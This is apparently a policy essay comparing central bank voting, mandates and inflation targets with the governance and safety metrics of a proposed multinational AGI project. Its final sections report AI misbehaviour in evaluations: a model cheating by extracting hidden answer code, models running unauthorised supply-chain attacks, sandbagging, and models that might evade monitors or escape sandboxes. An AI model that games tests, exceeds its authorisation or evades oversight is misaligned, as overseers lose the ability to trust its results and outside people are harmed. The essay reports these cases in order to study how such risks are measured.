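score = 5/6 × share of the euro area's GDP + 1/6 × share of its banks' total assets

A country with 6 per cent of the GDP and 12 per cent of the bank assets would score 7 per cent, so a large financial centre ranks somewhat higher than it would on GDP alone.

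The governors of the five highest-ranked countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands) share four votes, so each can vote 80 per cent of the time. The other 16 governors share 11 votes, so each can vote about 69 per cent of the time. The ranking determines only which group a country belongs to, so the German and Dutch governors vote equally often, although Germany's economy is about four times as large.

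Votes rotate among the governors every month. In any month, one governor from the five largest countries and five from the other 16 have no vote. Under a rule the ECB adopted in 2009, three of the smaller countries' 11 votes pass to different governors each month, so governors from those countries go without a vote for only one or two months at a time. Baez Seara and Deyanova (2026), in *A new member at the table*, stress that governors without a vote still attend every meeting, receive all the documents and may speak.

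A decision normally needs a simple majority of the votes, and the president breaks a tie. At least 14 of the 21 voters must take part.

The statute also forbids giving governors from the largest countries fewer turns to vote than the rest. With 18 governors, the 13 from smaller countries would have shared 11 votes and voted 85 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for those from the largest countries. With 19 governors, the smaller countries' figure falls to 79 per cent. The statute allowed the Council to postpone rotation until it had more than 18 governors, and the Council did so.

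When a 22nd country adopts the euro, the governors will split into three groups. The governors of the five largest countries will keep their four votes. Half of all governors, rounded up, will form a middle group with eight votes, and the governors of the smallest countries will share three. The table's figures for 19 to 21 governors match those from CIDOB (2024), a research institute in Barcelona, and the others follow from the statute's formula.

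| Number of national governors | Five largest countries | Middle-sized countries | Smallest countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| 20 | 80% | 73% | 73% |
| 21 (now) | 80% | 69% | 69% |
| 22 | 80% | 73% | 50% |
| 24 | 80% | 67% | 43% |
| 27 (every current EU member) | 80% | 57% | 38% |

Further growth of the euro area will mostly reduce how often governors from the smallest countries vote. When the 22nd country joins, the six smallest countries' governors will go from voting 69 per cent of the time to 50 per cent, while governors from middle-sized countries will vote slightly more often than they do now.

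The Fed's rotation is slower and less equal. New York's Reserve Bank president always votes, those of Chicago and Cleveland vote every second year, and the other nine vote every third year. The Fed's seven governors also have a majority of the FOMC's 12 votes, whereas the ECB's Executive Board has only six of 21. Even if EU leaders filled the whole Executive Board with obedient members, the board would still need the votes of five national governors for a majority.

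### Members, not delegates

By law, national governors are supposed to vote as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. The ECB (2003) called this "ad personam participation" and listed it among five principles for the rotation system. The statute forbids governors to seek or take instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them.

Another of the five principles was "representativeness", which fits awkwardly with the idea that governors vote as individuals. If a governor's country made no difference, the ECB could have drawn the 15 voters by lot instead of ranking governors by their countries' GDP. The governments evidently thought that nationality would matter, or that their citizens would think so.

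The rule still gives a governor who wants to resist pressure a legal reason to refuse a minister's request. The Council's proceedings are also confidential, so a government cannot easily check how its governor voted before deciding whether to reappoint him.

The Council departs from equal voting when it makes certain decisions about the ECB's own finances, such as how to divide its profits and losses. The national central banks own the ECB, and in these decisions each governor's vote is weighted by their bank's share of the capital, while the votes of Executive Board members have zero weight. Where the statute requires a qualified majority, the governors in favour must represent at least two thirds of the capital and at least half of the shareholders.

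Bulgaria's central bank has paid in about €106 million of the ECB's €9 billion in capital, so its governor has just over 1 per cent of the votes in decisions where votes are weighted by capital. On interest rates, his vote counts the same as anyone else's, but he can vote only 69 per cent of the time.

### The German objection and the habit of consensus

Large countries disliked the old system of equal votes. *Euro Area Enlargement and European Central Bank Reform* (Howarth, 2009) describes how their governors worried about its effect on monetary policy as more small countries prepared to join. Rotation let the large countries vote more often than the others, but each would sometimes have no vote. German critics found this hard to accept. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, has provided about a quarter of the ECB's paid-in capital and would bear a similar share of any losses, yet its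 president loses his vote every fifth month.

The Bundesbank's president, Joachim Nagel, had no vote at a closely contested meeting in September 2023, as the market-news site investingLive pointed out in *A little food for thought ahead of the ECB decision later* (2023). The Belgian, Estonian and Irish governors, who also tended to favour higher rates, had no vote either. The Council raised rates anyway. If it had voted narrowly to leave them unchanged, many Germans would have blamed the rotation schedule.

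Defenders of rotation can reply that Germany rarely goes without a vote, because a German usually sits on the Executive Board, whose members always have one. But this reply treats the board member as Germany's representative, and under the rule on personal capacity she is not.

The ECB says formal votes hardly matter because the Council takes most decisions by consensus. Jean-Claude Trichet, then the ECB's president, said in 2008 that the Council had never voted, and his successor Mario Draghi said in 2013 that it rarely did. Members can still disagree when they decide by consensus. Blot, Hubert and Labondance (2025), in *Dissent in Monetary Policy Decisions*, studied what ECB presidents told journalists after 258 meetings between 1999 and 2023, and found that the presidents had revealed some disagreement at 60 of them.

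*Behind closed doors* (Hayo and Méon, 2013) points out that there would have been no need to change the voting rules if the Council always reached consensus. A president who looks for consensus has to consider what would happen if the Council voted instead. Members who would win that vote can hold out for more, and a governor who cannot vote that month has less to bargain with.

Consensus also makes it easier to do nothing. Blot and colleagues found that news of disagreement lowered share prices only when the Council had left its policy unchanged. They suggest that investors were disappointed because the dissenters looked to them like a minority that could block action.

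### Do governors favour their home countries?

Because the Council does not publish individual votes, researchers have to infer what its members want. Hayo and Méon estimated the interest rate that each euro country would have chosen for itself between 1999 and 2006. They used a Taylor rule, a formula that describes how a central bank typically responds to the economy:

i = r* + π* + β(πᵉ − π*) + γx

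In this formula, i is the interest rate, r* is the normal interest rate after subtracting inflation, π* is the inflation target, πᵉ is expected inflation, and x is the gap between output and its normal level. The weights β and γ measure how strongly the central bank reacts to inflation and output. Hayo and Méon based them largely on how each country's central bank had behaved before the euro.

The study then combined the national rates under 14 scenarios and compared the results with the actual overnight rate. The typical error was 1.25 percentage points when every member cared only about the euro area as a whole. It was 1.22 points when members voted for the rate that suited their home countries and the middle vote decided the outcome. The best match, with an error of 0.91 points, was a scenario in which members bargained for the best rate for their own countries and larger economies counted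 for more.

Hayo and Méon conclude that members probably pursue national interests. But a bargain weighted by GDP produces roughly what the euro area as a whole needs on average, which an impartial member might also want. They acknowledge in a footnote that impartiality could be defined this way, but don't pursue it. Their best scenario differs from the euro-area average mainly by giving extra weight to countries with a citizen on the Executive Board. It also predicts an average interest rate of 3.77 per cent, but the actual average was 2.98 per cent.

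Some other studies of the ECB's early years found that it gave too much weight to conditions in France and Germany, but Jan-Egbert Sturm and Timo Wollmershäuser found in 2008 that small countries had more influence than their size justified.

The American evidence is more direct, because the Fed publishes its votes and, after five years, its transcripts. *Voting Right Rotation, Behavior of Committee Members and Financial Market Reactions* (Ehrmann, Tietz and Visser, 2022) reviews this research. Ellen Meade and Nathan Sheets, for instance, found in 2005 that FOMC members were more likely to vote for lower rates when unemployment was high in their home regions. A 1991 study found no such link, but Blot and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which regional conditions did influence members.

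Home bias therefore seems real at the Fed and likely at the ECB. It could be worse in an AGI project. The presidents of the Cleveland and Dallas Reserve Banks belong to the same country, while governors from two military rivals might each see the other's access to a powerful system as a threat.

### What happens when a member loses the vote

The order of the Fed's voting rotation has not changed since 1943, so economic conditions cannot affect whose turn it is. Ehrmann and colleagues used the rotation as a natural experiment to test two opposite predictions. Reserve Bank presidents without a vote might argue harder for their districts to compensate, or they might make less effort because it is less likely to change the result.

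The researchers examined transcripts of 160 FOMC meetings from 1994 to 2013 and the presidents' speeches between meetings. They measured tone by counting negative words. In years when presidents had a vote, the tone of their speeches was more than twice as sensitive to unemployment in their own districts as in years when they didn't. Their opening remarks at meetings followed a similar pattern, but their remarks over the whole meeting did not.

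So the right to vote made presidents put more weight on local conditions. Bond markets also reacted less to presidents' speeches in the years they could vote, even though they had more formal power then. Ehrmann and colleagues think this is because investors in US government bonds care less about local conditions.

However, members without a vote are not always more reliable. Ehrmann and colleagues cite Peter Tillmann's finding that non-voters who favoured higher interest rates tended to overpredict inflation and those who favoured lower rates tended to underpredict it, while voters' forecasts stayed near the consensus. Members who cannot vote may exaggerate to be heard. Both effects may be weaker at the ECB, where governors who lose their vote usually regain it within two months.

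### An AGI project with 30 countries

When EU governments approved the rotation system, they declared that it should not set a precedent for other EU institutions, according to the European Parliament's *Central Bank, European System of Central Banks ESCB*. It is still a useful starting point for an AGI project whose members differ greatly in size.

Suppose that 30 countries build AGI together. Each chooses one governor, and they jointly choose six full-time directors who always have a vote. The project ranks the countries by how much they contribute:

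score = 5/6 × share of the computing power + 1/6 × share of the funding

Suppose also that the largest contributor scores 40 per cent, the next four countries 10 per cent each, the next 15 countries 1.2 per cent each, and the last ten 0.2 per cent each. The table compares the results of the ECB's three-group formula with those of a company's rule, under which votes are proportional to contributions.

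| Members | Votes they share | How often each can vote | Average share of all votes, per member | Share if votes followed contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six directors | 6 | 100% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Largest contributor | 4, with the next four | 80% | 3.8% | 40% |
| Next four countries | 4, with the largest | 80% | 3.8% | 10% |
| Next 15 countries | 8 | 53% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Last ten countries | 3 | 30% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

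Rotation gives each of the ten smallest countries about seven times the influence it would have if votes were proportional to contributions. Their governors would also see the safety evidence and could question it at every meeting. With proportional votes, the largest country and any two of the next four would have 60 per cent of the votes and could ignore the other 27 countries. Under rotation, the five largest countries together have only four of the 21 votes.

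The largest contributor might not accept this, because it would supply about 40 per cent of the resources but get less than 4 per cent of the votes. It could also leave and take its data centres with it, whereas Germany could leave the ECB only by giving up the euro.

As a compromise, the project could copy the ECB's separate voting rule for financial decisions. Members would use the rotating votes for releases, halts and safety standards, and votes weighted by contribution for the budget and the division of profits. If budget decisions required two thirds of the contributions and half of the countries, the largest contributor could block any budget, since the others would have only 60 per cent, but it would need the support of at least 14 other countries to pass one. Computing power for safety tests would have to stay outside the budget so that the largest contributor could not block it.

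Ranking countries by computing power would encourage them to race to buy chips and build data centres. A country that moved from sixth place to fifth would be able to vote 80 per cent of the time instead of 53 per cent. Ranking by GDP would remove this incentive, because no government can quickly enlarge its economy, but a rich country could then contribute little and still vote often.

Rotation does not make meetings much faster, because it limits how many members vote, not how many speak. If all 36 members spoke for five minutes each, one round would take three hours, compared with 35 minutes on a board of seven. An AGI project could not wait for a full meeting to respond to a danger such as the theft of a model. The ECB's statute lets the Council delegate some powers to the Executive Board, and an AGI project could similarly let its six directors halt work immediately for up to two weeks.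 Only the full council could extend the halt or approve a release.

If the AGI project's council preferred consensus, as the ECB's does, the rule for what happens when members disagree would matter a great deal. A few determined governors could keep a dangerous project running if training continued unless the council stopped it, but they could only delay the project if each new stage needed the council's approval.

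In any given month, half of the 30 governors would have no vote. The ECB sets the dates of its interest rate meetings long in advance, but a proposal to release an AI system could come at any time, so its supporters might wait for a month when the strongest opponents could not vote. To prevent this, the project could set the date of the decision first and then draw the voters by lot within each group. It could also require new safety evidence before anyone brought back a rejected proposal, so that supporters could not try again with the next month's voters.

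A project that kept the ECB's monthly calendar would have to adjust it. In the groups of smaller countries, the number of votes that change hands each month equals the number of governors without a vote, minus two, which is five for the ten smallest countries in the example. If the three votes moved five places down a list of ten governors each month, they would alternate among the same six people, and the other four would never vote. The ECB's rules allow its Council to change the order to fix such problems. Moving the votes three places each month would solve this one, and each governor would then vote in three months out of every ten.

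## Mandates set by law and the inflation target

A board's *mandate* is the task and goal that legislation, a treaty or a charter assigns to it. The mandates of the big central banks are short and vague, so someone has to turn them into a numerical target before anyone can tell whether the board has succeeded.

### Three mandates

Congress gave the Fed its present goals in 1977. The Federal Reserve's *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives* lists them as "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". Economists call these three goals a dual mandate because long-term interest rates tend to be moderate when prices are stable and jobs are plentiful. Some politicians had wanted a stricter law. According to the Richmond Fed (2011), Senator Hubert Humphrey proposed explicit employment goals, government jobs if the economy fell short of those goals, and a larger role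 for the executive branch in monetary policy.

The FOMC adopted its 2 per cent target in January 2012. In the Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026), the committee applies the target to the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). It sets no numerical target for employment, because the highest level the economy can sustain is "not directly measurable" and changes mostly for reasons unrelated to interest rates.

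For the euro area, Article 127 of the treaty (European Union, 2016) makes price stability the "primary objective". The ECB must also support the EU's general economic policies, but only where this does not endanger price stability. The treaty sets no numerical target, so the ECB's Governing Council chose one itself in 1998, when it aimed for inflation below 2 per cent. Since 2021 it has aimed for exactly 2 per cent and considered inflation below the target just as bad as inflation above it.

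In Britain, an elected politician sets the inflation target. The *Bank of England Act 1998* requires the Bank to maintain price stability and, "subject to that", to support the government's economic policy. At least once a year, the Treasury must define price stability. In *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee*, Reeves (2024), the chancellor of the exchequer (Britain's finance minister), confirmed a target of 2 per cent inflation, measured by the consumer price index (CPI).

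| | Federal Reserve | ECB | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals in law | Employment, stable prices, moderate long-term rates | Price stability first | Price stability first |
| Who chose 2 per cent | The FOMC | The Governing Council | The Treasury |
| How to change the number | A vote of the FOMC | A decision of the Governing Council | A published notice from the Treasury |
| How to change the goals | An act of Congress | A treaty change that every member state ratifies | An act of Parliament |

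The Bank of England therefore has only instrument independence, while the Fed and the ECB also have some goal independence. The British arrangement leaves the political choice of target to a politician, but a chancellor who wanted a boom could raise the target to 4 per cent and bring back the commitment problem. The Treasury must publish any change and lay it before Parliament, so a chancellor could not do this quietly. In the euro area, no single government can loosen the target, but unelected officials chose it and voters have almost no way to change it.

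Some American critics think the Fed's mandate leaves it too much freedom. FinRegRag's *Central Bank Independence* points out that the Fed's holdings of securities grew from about $800 billion in 2005 to $6.4 trillion in 2025. It proposes legal limits on the interest rates the Fed may set and the money it may create. The Fed could depart from these limits temporarily in an emergency, but would need Congress's approval to do so for longer. These rules would make the Fed's conduct easier to check, but they would also bring politicians back into interest-rate decisions during a long crisis, when they may be most tempted to misuse them.

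Others would remove the employment goal. In May 2026, a House committee considered a bill to do this. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve’s Mandate* (2026) says that a single goal could make it easier for Congress to judge the Fed, but probably would not change the Fed's policy much. From 2000 to 2020, inflation averaged 2.1 per cent in the United States and 1.7 per cent in the euro area, where price stability comes first. From 2021 to 2025, the averages were 4.5 and 4.2 per cent.

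### How an inflation target works

Each month a statistical office collects the prices of a large basket of goods and services and combines them into an index, weighting each by how much households spend on it. Annual inflation is the percentage change in this index over twelve months. If the index was 125 last October and is 130 this October, inflation is 130/125 − 1, or 4 per cent.

Interest rates take a long time to affect prices, so a central bank targets its forecast of later inflation instead of next month's inflation. Suppose its economists expect inflation of 2.8 per cent in two years if interest rates stay where they are. The committee can look at forecasts with higher rates and choose a path for rates that should bring inflation back to about 2 per cent.

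The British target applies "at all times", but the remit lets the committee tolerate a temporary miss. If oil prices jump once and then stay level, they push up annual inflation for twelve months, after which the year-earlier prices also include the jump. Most of the job losses from an interest rate rise meant to cancel the jump would come after the inflation had passed. The committee has more reason to act if workers respond by demanding higher pay and firms then raise other prices. In an April 2026 letter to the chancellor, the Bank of England (2026) judged that larger and longer-lasting rises in energy prices would probably have bigger knock-on effects on pay and other prices.

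The governor must write such a letter whenever inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target. In it, the governor must explain why inflation missed the target, what the committee is doing about it and how soon inflation should return to 2 per cent. If inflation is still more than one percentage point from the target three months later, the governor must write again.

This flexibility has a weakness, because a committee can keep forecasting that inflation will be back on target in two years. But anyone can later compare those forecasts with actual inflation.

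### The miss of 2021 to 2023

American inflation rose above the target in the spring of 2021. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, called it "transitory". In June 2021 the Fed's leaders projected inflation of 1.6 to 2.5 per cent for 2022, but it turned out to be about 6.5 per cent. The FOMC did not raise interest rates until March 2022, when inflation was already about 7 per cent and unemployment only 3.7 per cent.

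In Britain inflation rose from 1.5 per cent in April 2021 to a peak of 11.1 per cent in October 2022. The economist Paul Ormerod, a critic of the Bank of England, counts only one month in five years when it was below 2 per cent (*It's not the Bank of England's job to support the Chancellor*).

The central banks had clearly missed their targets, but people disagreed about how much of the miss was their fault. The pandemic had disrupted supplies across the world, which no interest rate could have prevented. The slow response is harder to excuse, and a bad forecast explains it better than the wording of the mandates does. One theory is that the Fed waited because of its employment goal, but the Congressional Research Service points out that US unemployment had fallen below 5 per cent by September 2021, six months before the first rate rise. The ECB has no employment goal ranked equally with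 price stability, yet it waited until July 2022, when euro area inflation was above 8 per cent.

The Fed then raised its rate from almost zero to more than 5 per cent in 16 months, and by mid-2023 inflation was below 4 per cent. It had corrected much of its error, but households did not get back what they had lost, because prices were still far above their 2021 level and still rising, though more slowly.

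### Why the target influences decisions

An inflation target has no force of its own, since central bankers rarely lose their jobs for missing it. It still shapes what they do, because it has five useful properties:

1. **Everyone uses the same quantity.** A central bank cannot answer complaints about 7 per cent inflation by switching to a more flattering measure. Employment lacks this property, so nobody could prove the Fed's staff wrong when they overestimated the economy's spare capacity in the 1970s.
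2. **New figures arrive every month.** A governor who serves eight years will see 96 of them, enough to distinguish bad luck from bad policy.
3. **Someone outside the board does the measuring.** The people who set interest rates do not calculate inflation.
4. **Errors show early and can be corrected.** Inflation of 3 per cent is a warning that arrives well before 10 per cent, and higher interest rates can bring it down.
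5. **The board's instrument affects the result.** Over several years, monetary policy largely determines inflation, so it is fair to hold the board responsible.

The last property is weaker over short periods. In December 2025, Reeves (2025) told the Bank of England that government action on prices would lower CPI inflation by half a percentage point in the second quarter of 2026. A central bank should not get credit for a fall like that, or blame for higher inflation when the effect ends.

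### Protecting the people who measure

A president who cannot dismiss the Fed's governors may still be able to dismiss the person who produces the figures they rely on. In August 2025 Donald Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The BLS measures US employment and consumer prices, and many of its prices go into the PCE index, which the Fed uses for its inflation target. The bureau had just reported weak job growth in July and sharply reduced its estimates for the previous two months. Trump claimed she had "faked" the numbers, but AFP's *Trump names White House advisor Brett as replacement* (2026) reports that he gave no evidence.

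McEntarfer had a four-year term, but the law did not require cause to remove her. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter*, Congress probably could not add such a requirement.

McEntarfer's dismissal does not seem to have corrupted the figures. Mutikani (2026) reports in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that the bureau later published job losses and a jump in inflation. Trump first nominated a conservative critic of the bureau to replace her, but withdrew the nomination after Republicans resisted it. The Senate approved Brett Matsumoto, a career economist at the bureau, in August 2026. Hours before the vote, the bureau had published its largest downward revisions to job growth since the ones that led to McEntarfer's dismissal.

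Statistics can also get worse without anyone falsifying them. The bureau cut the sample of prices it collects for the CPI because it was short of money and staff. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. It could not collect all its data during a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025, so it never published monthly inflation rates for October and November.

Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any change in method and that the bureau will announce it in advance. But the Trump administration is removing job protections from about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. Erica Groshen, a former head of the bureau, fears that statisticians will be among them, although they do not make policy.

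In Argentina, political interference distorted the official inflation figures. In 2007 the government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index, and for several years official inflation was around 10 per cent while private estimates were often above 20. The government also fined consultancies for publishing their own estimates. A central bank with a 10 per cent target could have used the official figures to claim it was meeting that target.

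Britain's statistical office belongs to an authority that answers to Parliament instead of a minister. This makes it harder for a minister to punish the office for bad news, but it does not guarantee good data. In October 2023 the office had to suspend figures from its main employment survey because too few people were responding. Whoever does the measuring needs a secure budget and enough skilled staff, as well as protection from dismissal.

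### A mandate without a number

An AGI board's main task would be to prevent disasters, as central banks try to do when they protect financial stability. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has a legal duty to help "protect and enhance the stability of the financial system". The ECB's role under Article 127 is weaker, since it only has to contribute to other authorities' policies on stability. The Fed's 1977 goals do not include financial stability.

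HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025) is longer than the inflation remit and has no numerical target. In it, the Treasury asks the committee to watch for risks from investment funds, foreign crises, cyberattacks, AI and climate change, and to help with economic growth, London's competitiveness as a financial centre and home ownership. The law does not authorise the committee to act in ways it thinks would seriously damage the financial sector's contribution to growth. With so many aims and no agreed measure, a government can present almost any loosening of the rules as consistent with the mandate.

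In the April 2026 speech *Central bank independence*, Bailey argued that the basic case for delegating financial stability is the same as for inflation. Governments want a stable financial system but are tempted to lower standards so that banks will lend more. However, he said that "success in the world of financial stability comes when nothing happens", and he thinks the delegation itself is weaker than for inflation because nobody can capture financial stability in one number or say exactly where acceptable risk ends.

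A few years without a financial crisis are weak evidence that regulators are doing a good job. Suppose a country with careless regulators has a 5 per cent chance of a crisis each year, and good regulators would cut this to 2.5 per cent. The chance of no crisis in eight years is 66 per cent (0.95⁸) under the careless regulators and 82 per cent (0.975⁸) under the good ones. Either group would probably finish an eight-year term without a crisis, even though the annual risk is twice as high under the careless regulators.

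The costs of prevention are much easier to see. A bank knows how much profit it loses if it has to fund more of its lending with shareholders' money. Bailey says this produces far more direct lobbying than interest rates do, and that the lobbying grows as the last crisis recedes. He once quoted the economist Hyman Minsky's warning that people come to believe a new era has arrived. Afterwards someone politely suggested it was time to "retire Minsky", which Bailey thought proved Minsky's point.

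Each safeguard is also easy to attack separately, because regulators use many rules at once and removing any one may seem harmless even if the system needs the whole set. When the rules change, Parliament may have to change legislation too, so the central bank must work closely with the politicians it is supposed to be independent of. In his September speech, Bailey added that financial regulation draws more complaints about who wins and loses than monetary policy does. He concluded in April that independence over financial stability was "not robust enough".

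Regulators can partly measure how safe a bank is. They check how much of its own money could absorb losses, and they run stress tests, which estimate what it would lose in an imagined recession. But these measures cover only the dangers that someone thought to include. Lehman Brothers reported a main capital ratio of about 11 per cent, well above the international minimum, days before it collapsed in September 2008.

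Bailey proposes defining both of a central bank's tasks as protecting the value of money. Price stability protects what a pound can buy, and financial stability ensures that a pound in one bank account is worth the same as a pound in any other. This would give voters a clearer reason to care about bank regulation. He admits that this definition may not cover everything, because much lending now happens outside banks, through funds whose investors should expect possible losses.

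His definition also gives no early warning, because a deposit keeps its full value until the bank is in trouble. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed it the next day.

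## Can a safety mandate be measured like inflation?

An AGI board would need a measure that gives warning before a disaster, just as inflation of 3 per cent gives a central bank warning before it reaches 10 per cent. AI companies and researchers have suggested several: a limit on the probability of catastrophe, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, rates of misbehaviour in tests, counts of real incidents, and a written safety argument that reviewers judge. All of these can appear satisfactory while the danger grows.

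### A limit on the probability of catastrophe

Nuclear regulators express part of their safety goal as a number. A common benchmark is less than one core damage event per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that the board of a government-run project set similar limits for AI. The board might tolerate less risk of an irreversible loss of control than of other harms.

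A limit like this would tell the public how much risk the board may take. Proving that a system meets it is much harder. Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If each trial has a probability p of failing, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident, testers look for the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

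Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure raises the requirement by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Even the nuclear industry cannot prove this way that it meets its benchmark. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Five reactors suffered severe core damage (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), a rate of about one per 4,000 reactor-years.

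Engineers estimate how often each pump, valve and generator at a nuclear plant fails, and then work out which combinations of failures would melt the core. If two backup generators each fail to start once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, so the failures were not independent.

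The same problem is worse in AI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. If each layer failed one time in ten and the failures were independent, all four would fail together one time in 10,000. But the failures may not be independent, because a model capable of escaping from a sandbox, the closed environment where developers test it, may also be able to evade the system that monitors it.

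A rich project could afford to run 30,000 trials. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recently ran a hacking exercise in which a typical attempt cost $168, so 30,000 attempts would cost about $5 million. But 30,000 runs of one exercise mainly show how a model behaves in that exercise. The trials would have to cover the situations the model will encounter in use, and nobody has a list of those.

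A clean record for one version of a model is also weak evidence about the next, because further training can change how the model behaves. A reactor design can run for decades, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, withheld its successor later that month, and had another version ready for AISI to test by the start of December.

The choice of unit matters too. A limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years sounds remote, but if the limit were one in 10,000 tasks, a system that did a million tasks a day could fail 100 times a day and still comply.

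Anthropic usually describes its models' overall risk in words. In a 2025 pilot report it rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible", and it has used similar phrases in its system cards for new models. Readers can interpret such phrases very differently. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant by a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia, a phrase they had all approved. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

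Anthropic may be right not to give a number it cannot support. But a board with a mandate to keep risk "very low" could hardly ever be shown to have failed, because nobody could prove that the risk had risen from "very low" to "low".

### Capability thresholds

Testers can observe a system's capabilities without waiting for a disaster. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds each for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

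OpenAI's framework fully tracks a danger only if the company can measure it. At publication, OpenAI left some worrying abilities, such as deliberately underperforming on tests, in a research category because they did not yet meet the criteria for full tracking. A board that answered only for the fully tracked dangers could meet its mandate while neglecting the others.

OpenAI also does much of the measuring, and its leaders decide what to do about the results. In August 2026 it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI said it was tightening its standards, and it may well have been. But a board that can redefine its thresholds as models reach them is hard to hold to account. The FOMC, by comparison, kept its 2 per cent target when inflation reached 7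 per cent.

The measurements can be very unstable. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of work by a skilled human, that the model can complete half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended on how METR treated the model's cheating. Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer.

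| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest. If inflation figures were this sensitive to the choice of convention, a statistical office might report 2 per cent under one convention and 48 per cent under another. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based that conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had supplied.

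Tests also go out of date. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate weaknesses, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts.

The result does not prove that the model could break into any well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: the network had no human defenders, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI intended. Now that a model can pass every time, the test also cannot measure how much better the next model is. If the model had failed all 12 attempts, that would not have been very reassuring either, because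 its true success rate could still have been as high as 22 per cent.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a number that would not need new tests for each generation of models. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers set shared limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that it did not see in training. Developers usually report its logarithm:

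log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i before seeing it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and better models score lower. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce important new mathematics at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a limit they will not pass until they have better ways to monitor their models.

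Perplexity, like inflation, is a single number that a committee could set a target for, and OpenAI has tracked it for years. But OpenAI calculates it on its own internal code, which outsiders cannot see. Pachocki acknowledges that different companies' scores are hard to compare. He adds that nobody knows the lowest possible score, so as models approach it, a small improvement in the score could reflect a large gain in ability.

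Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements from later stages of training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. The AI blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models became far more capable in that time, and a limit on perplexity would not have detected the improvement.

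Perplexity does not measure safety. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one of them would sabotage its developer. Pachocki's plan therefore needs a second test to determine whether people can monitor a model well enough for it to pass the limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he has not specified how to measure this or who would verify it.

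### Misbehaviour in tests

A board could also track how often a model does something its instructions forbid. In simulated hacking exercises before the release of GPT-6 Astra, AISI counted how often models attacked software they had no permission to attack, including by planting malicious code in programs that other people install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

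A test by OpenAI ranked Astra and Sol the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time in that test, while Astra never did. Both results may be correct, because a model can behave well in one situation and badly in another. But a board that had to report one rate could choose the test that made its project look better.

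Small samples add to the uncertainty. AISI's percentages would fit, for example, 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol in 48 runs each. If GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, finding no attacks would still be consistent with a true rate of about 6 per cent, the same as Sol's observed rate.

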